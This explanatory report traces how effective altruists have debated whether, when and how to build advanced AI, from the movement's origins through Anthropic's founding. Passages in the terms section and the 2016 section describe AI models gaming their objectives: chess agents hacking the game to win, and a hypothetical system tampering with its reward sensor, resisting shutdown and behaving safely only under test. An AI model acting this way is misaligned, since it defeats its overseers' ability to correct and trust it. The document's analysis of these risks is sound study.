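# Should advanced AI be built? The views of effective altruists from the movement's beginnings to 2026

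## The movement, the question and the range of answers

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to look for the best ways to do good and act on what they find, mostly through their donations and careers. It took shape between about 2009 and 2012. The timeline in the *CEA press kit*, from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), starts in 2009 with Giving What We Can, a charity that asks people to pledge 10% of their income. In 2011 the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded CEA at Oxford, and the movement got its name.

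Two of the principles that CEA lists explain much of what came later. Scope sensitivity means that saving a billion lives matters far more than saving ten, and that effort should be allocated accordingly. Impartiality means giving no extra weight to those who are nearby or similar to oneself. People who hold both principles tend to extend their concern to other countries, then to other species, and then to future centuries.

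Since about 2015 the movement has been a main source of people, money and arguments for work on the dangers of advanced AI. It has never settled whether, when or under what conditions anyone should build such AI.

### How effective altruists compare causes

Most effective altruists judge a problem by three criteria. Coefficient Giving (2025), the movement's largest funder, defines importance as how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, neglectedness as how little philanthropic money it attracts, and tractability as how much more progress such money could buy. Its example is lead poisoning, which causes around a million deaths a year, about as many as malaria. Before 2024 the problem received only $10 million to $15 million a year in philanthropic funding. In Bangladesh, blood lead levels fell by roughly 30% after the food safety authority acted against lead in turmeric.

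The criteria can also work as a formula. The careers charity 80,000 Hours redefined tractability, which it calls solvability, as the percentage of a problem that a doubling of resources would solve; it announced the change as 80,000 Hours (2017), in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*. With solvability in that form, the three factors multiply:

(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

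The middle terms cancel. The last factor on the left is neglectedness. An extra $1 million raised yearly philanthropic spending on lead by 7 to 10%, but it would raise spending on a cause that already received a hundred times as much by 0.1% or less.

Some inputs are fairly solid. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's main website, insecticide-treated bednets save a child's life for about $5,500, while rich governments will typically spend over $1 million to save one. The inputs for AI are mostly judgements. When 80,000 Hours scored problems in 2016, it put risks from AI more than six points above health in developing countries, according to *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. Two points on its scale stood for a factor of ten, so risks from AI came out over a thousand times more promising. That figure followed from the charity's baseline assumptions,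 which readers could change in an online quiz. Nobody can directly measure a fall in the probability of catastrophe, and Coefficient Giving relies more on qualitative comparison where goals are that hard to measure.

### How AI came to stand beside poverty and animals

AI entered the movement through concern for the far future. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the early movement in *Four focus areas of effective altruism*, posted under the name lukeprog (2013). He listed the areas roughly in order of size and visibility: poverty reduction, "meta" work such as promoting the movement itself, the far future, and animal suffering.

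Longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, rests on the argument that future people matter about as much as people alive now and that astronomical numbers of them could exist. Nearly all the value at stake would therefore lie in the future, and preventing a catastrophe that would cut it off would be worth more than almost anything else. An objection nearly as old is that work on nearer goals, such as reducing poverty, might do more for the far future than work aimed at it directly, a view that lukeprog attributed to Holden Karnofsky and Paul Christiano, both active in the movement's debates.

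A later essay, *Why do effective altruists support the causes we do*, explains the movement's three best-known causes by who benefits from them: present humans, non-human animals, and future conscious beings. AI risk was in the last group, but the case for working on it no longer depends on concern for future beings. If AGI arrives within a decade or so, its victims would include people now alive, and a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. 80,000 Hours, which has ranked AI among its top problems since 2016, now holds that someone who cares nothing for future generations could still plausibly put AI and pandemics first if they expect transformative AGI by about 2030. In April 2025 the charity shifted its whole programme towards AGI.

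AI safety's success has weakened its ties to the movement. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, observed that AI safety had become a field with its own institutions, and that its student groups were often displacing EA groups on campus. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, wrote that many newcomers to AI safety join because they care about AI, without coming through EA.

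### The bodies that recur

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and has helped the couple give away over $4 billion. 80,000 Hours publishes research on which problems and careers matter most and advises people one to one. CEA runs conferences, supports local groups and hosts the EA Forum, the website where members argue in public.

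The rationalist community overlaps with all of these. It focuses on thinking clearly and correcting bias, and its main forum is LessWrong. MIRI, a research institute in the same circles, ran LessWrong in 2013, while doing research meant to let humanity "one day build Friendly AI". CEA insists that effective altruism and rationalism are different and that many people hold to only one.

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can. Usage varies, and 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI* defines it as AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, which requires more skill but over a narrower range. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. A person may accept AGI and still want to forbid superintelligence.

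Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or humanity intend. 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control* describes two ways it fails. In specification gaming, a system does what its instructions literally say but not what was intended. When researchers told AI models only to win at chess, some hacked the program so that it declared checkmate. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that happened to fit its training instead of the intended one. An AI trained on a simple racing game had always passed a coin on its route, and it kept veering towards the coin even when that took it off the shortest route.

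An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. The definition includes a future in which people survive but AI systems permanently make all the important decisions.

A pause is a fixed or open-ended halt to training AI models beyond some level of capability. People can still use existing models during a pause. In a unilateral pause, one company or country stops whether or not its rivals do. Prohibition is a legal ban on building superintelligence, with no set end date.

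### Reading the view of a movement with no spokesperson

No organization can answer the question for the movement. CEA states that effective altruism "is not an organization", and it keeps no register of affiliated groups. According to *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP report published by eNCA, the movement also has no leader, and CEA supports it without directing it. Any claim that "effective altruists want" something about AI therefore has to rest on surveys, leaders' writing, grants or career choices, each of which can mislead.

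Surveys can measure opinion, and repeated surveys can show how it changes. But nobody has a list of effective altruists to sample from, so the results describe whoever chose to answer. CEA counts over 60,000 newsletter subscribers, but only about 11,400 logged-in visitors to the Forum and about 7,200 people at its in-person events. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, an article in the philosopher Peter Singer's newsletter, Jamil (2026) refers to tens of thousands of people. Survey respondents may also rank AI as the top cause without saying whether it should be built.

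Leaders' writing explains why people hold their views and where they disagree, which a survey cannot do, but it is a poor guide to how widely each view is shared. MacAskill admits that he is unusually keen on AI issues other than takeover, and reports that most analysis of them in and around the movement happens in person, in private chat channels or in unpublished documents. Olvera argues that outsiders mistake a loud minority, who put the chance of AI wiping out humanity above 50%, for the whole movement.

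Grants show what donors will pay for, which differs from what the movement emphasises. Over 60% of grant money from EA-linked organisations between 2012 and 2023 went to global health. CEA's head, Zachary Robinson, told the news agency AFP, in a report republished by eNCA, that AI safety now gets the most emphasis while health gets much more money. This is partly because nets for millions of families cost more than a team of researchers. A large share of the money also comes from one couple. Even a grant for AI work doesn't show whether the donor thinks advanced AI should be built. Open Philanthropy reportedly gave $30 million in 2017 to OpenAI, later the maker of ChatGPT (Scribner 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). A donor could make such a gift to speed the company up or to gain some say over its safety.

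Choosing a career takes more commitment than stating an opinion, so career choices are weighty evidence of people's views, but they are just as ambiguous. Someone who joins an AI company may think the company should exist, or may think that it will exist anyway and needs careful staff. Pay makes these choices even harder to interpret. MacAskill puts starting packages for technical safety work at some employers at around $1 million a year, including shares. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, treats the movement's closeness to the companies as a reason to doubt that it can oppose them.

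Because the movement has no membership, this report describes each person quoted from here on as a self-described effective altruist, an employee of a body that EA donors fund, EA-adjacent, or an outsider. EA-adjacent people share the movement's debates, funding or circles without calling themselves effective altruists. These distinctions are needed for people such as Dario and Daniela Amodei, who run the AI company Anthropic. The company had deep EA ties among its early staff and funders, but Scribner found that neither of the Amodeis has identified as an effective altruist. The distinction has mattered politically since September 2026, when the Trump administration began attacking the movement by name.

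### Six positions

The answers differ mainly because effective altruists disagree about how dangerous advanced AI would be and what people can feasibly do about it. The table describes each position in terms its defenders would accept. The if-then commitments in the third row are promises to stop or add safeguards if a model shows a specified dangerous capability. A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is an AI company's published set of these commitments.

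| Position | Belief about risk | Belief about feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibit superintelligence | Building it would probably end in extinction or permanent loss of control, and no one can name a date by which that will change. | Governments can agree on a ban and enforce it. Alignment research cannot be relied on to succeed in time. |
| Pause until alignment is solved | The danger is grave now but would fall sharply with a solution, and the benefits are worth waiting for. | The leading developers can stop together, and researchers would use the time well enough to find a solution and recognise it. |
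| Build under if-then commitments | The danger is serious but arrives with particular capabilities, which current models lack or which safeguards can contain. | Tests can detect those capabilities early enough, and companies or regulators will keep to the promise when it is costly. |
| Have cautious developers lead | The danger is serious and depends heavily on who gets there first. | A general halt is out of reach. A careful company can stay in front without much quickening the race, and can spend its lead on safety. |
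| Build soon | The danger is small, or smaller than the harm of delay to people whom AI could save from disease and poverty. | Engineers can fix alignment problems as they appear. A halt would fail, or would hand the lead to someone worse. |
| AI is not the priority | Extreme danger is remote or speculative, or is real but beyond the influence of altruists. | Donors can help poor people and animals now, with results they can check. |

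Estimates of risk do not correspond closely to the rows. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, asked researchers to review his report on AI systems that seek power. Their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from such systems by 2070 ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, according to 80,000 Hours. People who give the same estimate can also disagree. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who argue that AI is easy to control, put the chance of catastrophic takeover at roughly 1%. 80,000 Hours considers a 1% chance a reason to act, since nobody would ignore a 1% chance of a plane crashing.

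People who agree about the danger often disagree about what to do because they differ on what is feasible. Of two researchers who both fear extinction, one might back a pause because she expects the United States and China to reach an agreement, while the other joins a careful company because he does not expect one. As 80,000 Hours points out, a developer may race because it thinks a rival's plans are riskier, so a sincere wish to reduce the danger can still speed up the race. One person might also combine these positions by preferring a joint halt, doubting that it will happen, and working under if-then commitments in the meantime.

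The last row covers a separate question, where the next donation or career should go. A donor can give everything to malaria nets and still favour a ban on superintelligence. 80,000 Hours says it puts AI first because of a set of contestable beliefs: that AGI will be transformative and may come soon, that extreme risks deserve special weight, that all future generations matter, and that uncertain bets are worth making. Someone who rejects these beliefs would rank factory farming and global health higher. If they also think animals don't matter morally, they might put global health first.

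## Before 2015: build it, delay it or steer it

Effective altruists took most of their early ideas about AI from people who were writing before the movement existed. The two most influential were Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, and Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, both EA-adjacent. Between 1996 and 2014, they and their critics variously argued for building superintelligence as fast as possible, for waiting until someone knew how to make it safe, and for changing the order in which dangerous and protective technologies arrive. Hardly anyone argued that humanity should never build superintelligence.

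### The Singularity Institute changes its aim

Yudkowsky at first advocated speed. In *Sites*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (1996) announced an essay containing an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He used "the Singularity" to mean the technological creation of an intelligence greater than any human's.

Four years later, Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) explained how to get there. Programmers would write a "seed AI" that was at first less intelligent than a human but could redesign itself, and each redesign would make it better at the next one. He wanted it finished by 2010, preferably by 2005. He also proposed a nonprofit to fund and organise the work. The Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, started in July 2000.

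Safety was already one reason Yudkowsky wanted to build superintelligence quickly. He thought nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, probably through war. He believed a superintelligence could prevent this, so it had to be built first. In case nanotechnology came first, he wanted survival stations in space ready to keep some people alive. He saw AI regulation as a threat to human survival because it could delay superintelligence. He told supporters to prepare to fight regulation and to evade any that passed, if necessary by moving the project to Australia or China.

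His view changed in two steps. In June 2001, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001) described the design an AI would need to be benevolent, or "Friendly". Yudkowsky's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* reports that by the time the Institute gained charitable status, it was studying Friendly AI alongside seed AI and had begun to promote it. But Yudkowsky still did not seriously expect to fail.

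The second step came in late 2002, by his account in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). He asked what his AI proposals of 1997 would really have done, and concluded that they would have killed everyone, including him. Until then he had believed that if humanity survived nanotechnology, the Singularity would follow and would be too smart to go wrong. He had also argued that a project which paused to work on safety would lose to rivals who didn't care about it. He now thought this missed the point, because even the most careful project might not be careful enough. The only policy that would have saved him, he thought, was "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

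A memoir written six years later may tidy up the order of events, but his writings from 1996 and 2000 confirm where he started.

Shane Legg, an outsider who went on to co-found the AI company DeepMind, objected in the comments. He wrote that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things, and that solving it would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so the cautious project would not be first. Another reader replied that there was no point in finishing sooner with a plan that nobody knew to be good. Both can be right, because a project can fail to protect anyone either by being so cautious that a careless rival beats it or by winning with a lethal design of its own.

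The Institute still wanted to build superintelligence but was no longer in a hurry. A later paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, described the Institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly make themselves smarter. In 2012 the Institute still hoped to build a Friendly AI itself.

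### Astronomical waste

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) gave a general argument for putting safety before speed. He began by making the case for putting speed first seem overwhelming.

An advanced civilisation could settle other stars. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly ten trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around each, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people at a time, and every second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be far greater. Bostrom took one estimate of a star's potential computing power, 10⁴² operations per second, and divided it by the roughly 10¹⁷ that a human brain performs. Across the supercluster, that came to about 10³⁸ potential lives lost per century of delay, or 10²⁹ per second.

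Bostrom argued that preventing extinction matters more than speeding up technology, even though, on these figures, bringing settlement forward by one second would create more lives than any other charitable gift could save. In his view, extinction would lose the whole future and a delay only a small part of it, because galaxies last for billions of years and nobody can realistically change the date of settlement by more than years or decades.

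Simple arithmetic shows how lopsided the comparison is. Suppose the usable future lasts T years and its value is spread evenly over them. A delay of d years then loses d/T of the total. Cutting existential risk by p gains about p of the total. The delay is worth accepting as long as

d/T < p, or d < pT

If T is one billion years and p is one percentage point, the longest worthwhile delay is 0.01 × 1,000,000,000, or ten million years. Bostrom's figure is "over 10 million years". A ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by more than a millionth of a percentage point.

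The rule slightly understates the case for waiting, because a delay loses value only in futures where humanity survives. If q is the chance of survival after the risk has been cut, the longest justified delay is pT/q. If q is 50%, cutting the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of twenty million years.

This reasoning suits a total utilitarian, who wants as much wellbeing as possible and counts people who would otherwise never exist. Bostrom argued that many other views support the same conclusion if they add up welfare across people and do not heavily discount the future. He made an exception for views that count only people who exist now or will exist anyway. Someone who holds such a view must weigh the risk of catastrophe against the chance that people alive today will die of old age before the benefits arrive, and that chance is a reason to favour speed.

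According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* page, Bostrom's title referred to the loss from expanding into space late, but writers who now cite "astronomical waste" in support of longtermism usually mean the loss from never expanding.

Ten million years is the delay worth accepting for a one-point cut in total risk, which includes the risk from everything else that might happen in the meantime, so the figure does not justify every long delay. Suppose that war, pandemics and other technologies carry a 0.01% chance of existential catastrophe each year, and that a safe superintelligence would end those dangers. Waiting a century would then add about one percentage point of risk, which would cancel the gain from making AI one point safer. The longest delay worth accepting would fall from ten million years to about a hundred. In his plan of 2000, Yudkowsky assumed a much higher risk from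 nanotechnology, so he could treat haste as the safe choice. A total utilitarian who accepts Bostrom's whole argument could still want to build AI quickly if they thought the other risks were high enough.

### Karnofsky's critique and "tool AI"

Holden Karnofsky, who ran GiveWell with a colleague, asked whether donors could do anything useful about advanced AI. EA donors fund GiveWell, and its judgement carried weight with them. On GiveWell's blog, Karnofsky wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that people were wrong to laugh the subject off, but that the Singularity Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors (GiveWell 2010). In 2011 he debated the matter with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and EA-adjacent donor who supported the Institute. Tallinn hoped for inventions such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut down a misbehaving AI, but both men recognised that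 such work was hard to value so long before it would be used (Tallinn and Karnofsky 2011).

In May 2012, Karnofsky published his full critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, arguing that the Institute's work would probably have no effect and, if it had any, would make a catastrophe more likely.

Karnofsky first took the Institute's plan on its own terms. Even if it built an AGI with goals it believed to be Friendly, and a hundred of the world's most capable people checked the proof that they were, he put the chance of disaster above 90%. The proof might contain a mistake, the formal definition of safety might not match what the Institute meant, or the AI might have a faulty model of the world. Complex plans usually fail without feedback, he argued, and this one allowed no trial run.

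Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He agreed that the problem was hard but asked how anyone could know in advance what so many careful people would miss. Human values are complicated, he argued, but finitely so. He would be fairly relaxed about the outcome if there were two hundred years to work on it and no penalty for wrong guesses. But no one expected to have two hundred years, and Karnofsky's complaint was that a wrong guess would be fatal.

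Karnofsky's second objection drew the most attention. He thought the Institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then start driving. Since programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, Karnofsky expected they could build AGI as a tool too. It would have no goals of its own and so no reason to deceive anyone. People could examine its plans before acting on them and use it to work out how to build a safe agent.

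Yudkowsky replied that "just make suggestions" is easy to say in English but very hard to program. No machine can check every possible plan, so a tool has to search selectively, and what it finds depends on how it searches. If it then recommends a DNA sequence that will produce a cure for cancer, people may have no way to confirm that the protein will fold as predicted. Telling it to prefer plans that users understand creates new problems. In an example he borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine truthfully predicts that the patient will soon die, the patient commits suicide on reading this, and the disease is gone at no cost.

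He also doubted that developers would build only tools. Workers do not approve each movement of a factory robot, and trading programs buy and sell shares in microseconds, because waiting for a human often does more harm than good.

The two men continued the discussion in the comments, using the example of AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Karnofsky proposed a program that would calculate AIXI's best plan, print it and answer questions about it, but have no code for carrying it out. People would adjust the program until its plans looked safe. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI can only pursue goals about its own sensory inputs, and that nobody knew how to give it a goal about the outside world, so it would have no useful plan to print.

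Later events support parts of both arguments. Developers made powerful AI by experiment, as Karnofsky expected, and its first popular form was a chatbot that answered questions, which showed that tool AI was possible. Companies then gave the same models the ability to run code and operate computers, for the commercial reasons Yudkowsky had described.

Karnofsky's third objection was that the Institute's work would matter only if AGI arrived in a sudden jump. If weaker systems changed the world first, he argued, theories devised in 2012 would be useless by the time anyone needed them. He compared the effort to designing Facebook before the internet. Muehlhauser, the Institute's head, responded in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012) that its researchers were not committed to one design and that their job was to become expert in judging which lines of research would stay relevant.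 One reader found this answer unsettling from an organisation more than ten years old, because it sounded like a way to avoid saying anything specific.

Karnofsky also criticised the organisation itself, which had few impressive endorsements and few results, and had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009 out of a budget of $541,080. Supporters often told him that with stakes so high, even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. He rejected this as a form of "Pascal's mugging", in which the promise of a vast reward makes up for having almost no evidence, and noted that the Institute's leading figures rejected it too. Muehlhauser accepted the complaints about the Institute's past competence.

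Karnofsky still called reducing the risk of human extinction a relatively promising area for philanthropy, and he put it on the agenda of GiveWell Labs, which grew into Open Philanthropy. He advised donors who cared about the cause to set their money aside for better organisations. Within a few years he was directing some of the largest grants in the field.

### Could anyone have stopped it?

Neither side of that debate proposed a ban, but a reader of Muehlhauser's reply suggested trying to prevent AGI for the foreseeable future. The reader argued that even a delay of ten thousand years, with progress continuing in other areas, would be worth it if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by 1%. By Bostrom's arithmetic, a cut of one percentage point would justify a delay a thousand times as long.

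Muehlhauser thought a ban unenforceable. Nuclear weapons need rare material and heavy equipment, which inspectors can track, while AI research needed only "a few computers". He also argued that no one could tell dangerous code from harmless code before dangerous AI existed, and that the money and military power at stake would tempt every government to cheat. The incentives to cheat have since grown, but his first argument is weaker now, because training the most capable models takes data centres full of specialised chips, which are far easier to find than a few computers.

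### Changing the order of inventions

Even if a ban was out of reach, people could still try to influence which technologies came first. Bostrom had proposed this in a 2002 paper on existential risks. He called it differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. A vaccine platform that is ready before someone can engineer a pandemic is much more useful than one that arrives afterwards.

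Bostrom applied the idea to AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the subject to a much wider public. He started from the conjecture that humanity will eventually acquire every important basic capability that is technically possible, unless scientific and technological work effectively stops. He concluded that the order and timing of inventions may matter a great deal even if their arrival doesn't depend on anyone's choice, whereas opponents of regulation often conclude from the same conjecture that resistance is futile.

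For AI, Bostrom thought the invention that had to come early was a solution to what he called the control problem, which includes alignment. Other things being equal, he welcomed anything that gave researchers more time to find one. He was therefore wary of faster computer hardware, which would bring machine intelligence sooner and let developers build it by brute force, with less understanding of what they had made.

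He also distinguished two kinds of danger. A state risk, such as nuclear war, lasts as long as the world stays in a certain condition, so it adds up year by year, which is a reason to leave that condition sooner. A step risk comes with a single transition, and its size depends mainly on how well people have prepared, which is a reason to take time over it. He treated the arrival of superintelligence as a step risk. But a superintelligence that people could control would remove many state risks, including those from nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Like Yudkowsky in 2000, he therefore preferred superintelligence to come before advanced nanotechnology, but he wanted the control problem solved first.

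The approach requires a lot of foresight. Bostrom gave the example of whole brain emulation, the copying of a human brain into a computer, which some people favoured as a safer route to machine intelligence. Research on it might instead teach developers enough about the brain to build an AI that imitated parts of how it works, which could be more dangerous than a faithful copy or an AI designed from scratch. Work on controlling AI can also backfire if it makes AI more useful and so attracts more investment.

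Bostrom compared humanity facing superintelligence to children playing with a bomb. A sensible child would put it down and fetch an adult, but there are many children, each with a trigger. Bostrom thought there was almost no chance that they would all put it down. He therefore advised his readers to use the time left to work on the control problem and to build a community of capable people and donors who took it seriously.

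## 2015 to 2021: solve alignment first and work with the builders

In January 2015, six months after Bostrom's book came out, people who feared superintelligence met in Puerto Rico with the people most likely to build it. Over the next six years, the movement's largest donor and its main careers charity paid for alignment research and sought influence inside the leading AI companies, and hardly anyone asked those companies to stop.

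### Puerto Rico

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn and others had founded the year before, ran the meeting. Its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the programme and guest list. All three founders of DeepMind sat on the organising committee. In a session on whether an intelligence explosion was "science or fiction", Bostrom, Tallinn and Elon Musk gave talks, and Yudkowsky sat on the panel with Legg, who had argued with him in blog comments seven years earlier. The organisers asked what people could do to make a good outcome more likely. For the session on law, they asked how legislation could "best protect the AI industry and consumers". They scheduled nothing on whether to build human-level AI. They kept journalists out and barred guests from sharing one another's remarks, so there is no public record of whether anyone raised that question privately.

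Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015) announced the resulting letter on 11 January. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) recommended more research on making sure that AI systems "do what we want them to do", and suggested that AI might help end disease and poverty. More than 8,000 people signed, among them Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Ord and DeepMind's founders. Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, also signed, though he thought fears of superintelligence were overblown. People with such different views could all support more research, but a call to halt AI development would have divided them.

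Within months, the institute had funding for a programme of grants for AI safety research. Musk paid for most of it, and Open Philanthropy (2017) reported adding $1,186,000.

### AI risk becomes a priority

In 2012 Karnofsky advised donors to set their money aside, but in May 2016 he announced that AI risk would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy that year. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) defined "transformative AI" as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and gave it at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years.

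That estimate helped change his mind about whether early research was worth funding. Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that his old objection, that early safety work would be obsolete by the time it was needed, was weaker if transformative AI might arrive within 20 years. He had also learned of specific problems that researchers could start on immediately. For example, a program that learns to play Atari games tries to maximise its score. A far more capable system trained the same way, but acting in the real world, could get the maximum reward by tampering with the sensor that reports it and then preventing anyone from switching the system off. It might look safe in every test and do this only after release.

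Karnofsky still expected AI to do more good than harm, and he thought a catastrophic accident fairly unlikely. He believed that regulating AI then would "probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive", because it would slow useful systems that posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad. He also worried that people paid to study the misuse of AI would have an incentive to attract attention, which might lead to regulation too early. Before publishing, his team spoke to 25 AI researchers and met fewer strong sceptics than expected, although a few prominent researchers who were probably sceptical declined to talk. He acknowledged that his advisers and the EA community might be an echo chamber.

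A month earlier, 80,000 Hours had published its own profile of the problem, *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016), which put total funding for research on the risks at well under $10 million a year. Robert Wiblin, who worked for the charity, wrote a fuller profile in 2017. He estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world worked directly on the problem and that speeding AI up received more than a hundred times as much money. He put the risk of a serious catastrophe within a century at 1% to 10%, and thought that doubling the effort would cut that risk by about a hundredth.

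A rough calculation shows why such figures persuaded people. If the risk was 5% and the catastrophe would kill all 7.5 billion people then alive, cutting the risk by 1%, from 5% to 4.95%, would prevent 3.75 million expected deaths. Even if that took an extra $10 million a year for a hundred years, each death prevented would cost about $270, compared with roughly $5,500 to save a child with bednets. But the 1% was a guess, and if it was twenty times too high, the advantage over bednets would disappear.

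Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Open Philanthropy funded, made a similar complaint in a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that the classic arguments for AI risk had received too little scrutiny, although they had already influenced millions of dollars in funding and many people's career choices. He still favoured expanding the field.

Because the field was short of people, Wiblin advised readers who could complete a PhD in a top-20 computer science programme to consider technical safety research, at a university or at a company such as DeepMind or OpenAI. He gave the example of Paul Christiano, who had moved from independent safety research to a job at OpenAI. Others could study policy, but Wiblin warned them that promoting AI as a strategic advantage could start an arms race. He did not suggest campaigning for a slowdown.

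### The grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy made its largest bet on working with the builders when OpenAI was a nonprofit a little over a year old. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) describes a grant of $30 million, paid at $10 million a year for three years. In return, Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy received no shares. OpenAI had originally asked for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this arrangement instead.

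Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI's work probably deserved support in its own right, but it justified the grant by the partnership. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for alignment research and serious study of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy expected that organisations at the leading edge would largely determine whether safety research became respectable and how governments responded when transformative AI was close. It saw only two such organisations, OpenAI and DeepMind.

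The same reasoning explains the size of the grant. Open Philanthropy thought its work on AI would matter most if transformative AI came within 20 years. In that case, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on safety. If events took another course, having someone inside OpenAI would help Open Philanthropy understand and react to them, whereas funding one line of research might help in only one scenario. Open Philanthropy was also more comfortable giving a large sum to an organisation that had other funders and would not come to depend on it. Seven months later, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017), it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of what it gave OpenAI.

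Open Philanthropy had earlier disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis on spreading AI as widely as possible, because some breakthroughs might have to stay secret. By 2017 it no longer knew of any clear disagreement between them. It planned to consider renewing the grant after three years by asking whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Christiano and Dario Amodei, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

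In the sharpest public objection, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, the EA-adjacent blogger Ben Hoffman argued that the grant was a mistake whether or not OpenAI's research led towards superintelligence. If it did, OpenAI was becoming a close rival to DeepMind. A company with a comfortable lead can stop to check its work, but one that fears being overtaken may skip precautions, and its rival may then do the same. By publishing its results, OpenAI would also help developers who cared less about safety. If the research did not lead towards superintelligence, OpenAI was drawing money, talent and Karnofsky's time away from people working on the real problem.

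Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, added that donors had pledged OpenAI a billion dollars, so it hardly needed another 3%. He thought the benefit to OpenAI was Open Philanthropy's endorsement, which later donors would take as a sign that experts approved.

Commenters answered that Google and Facebook also had large AI laboratories, so the race did not depend on OpenAI. One argued that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, had done far more than OpenAI to increase competition in Asia. Another expected researchers to take safety more seriously when a capable laboratory raised it than when MIRI did. These replies weaken the charge that OpenAI started a race, but a new competitor can still speed up an existing race.

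People were still arguing about the grant years later. In the EA Forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one participant who had gone through messages from 2016 and spoken to Karnofsky saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the money. The participant thought it would most likely have had to raise funds sooner and create its for-profit arm before 2019. A critic replied with a model in which each $1 million spent on research has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough that attracts large investors.

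The disagreement depends on how much of the other donors' pledged billion dollars OpenAI could actually use. The less it could use, the more Open Philanthropy's money helped to build the company. In the critic's model, the chance of at least one breakthrough after n draws is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. If OpenAI could otherwise afford 100 draws, an extra $30 million would raise its chance of success from 63% to 73%. If it could use the whole billion, the grant would make almost no difference.

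The benefit is even harder to measure. The same defender recalled that Karnofsky had kept safety and governance on the agenda, but conceded that it is hard to show what any one director changes.

### Anthropic

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Former staff told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that the founders thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's head. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism.

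Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI, so they started another company. In May 2021, Anthropic (2021) announced $124 million in funding for research on large AI systems that would be "steerable, interpretable, and robust". Such research takes a lot of computing power, because some properties of large models can only be studied by someone who has one. But the company also said it meant to make its systems more capable and to deploy them. Hoffman had objected to the same combination at OpenAI, and his point about close rivals applied to Anthropic too.

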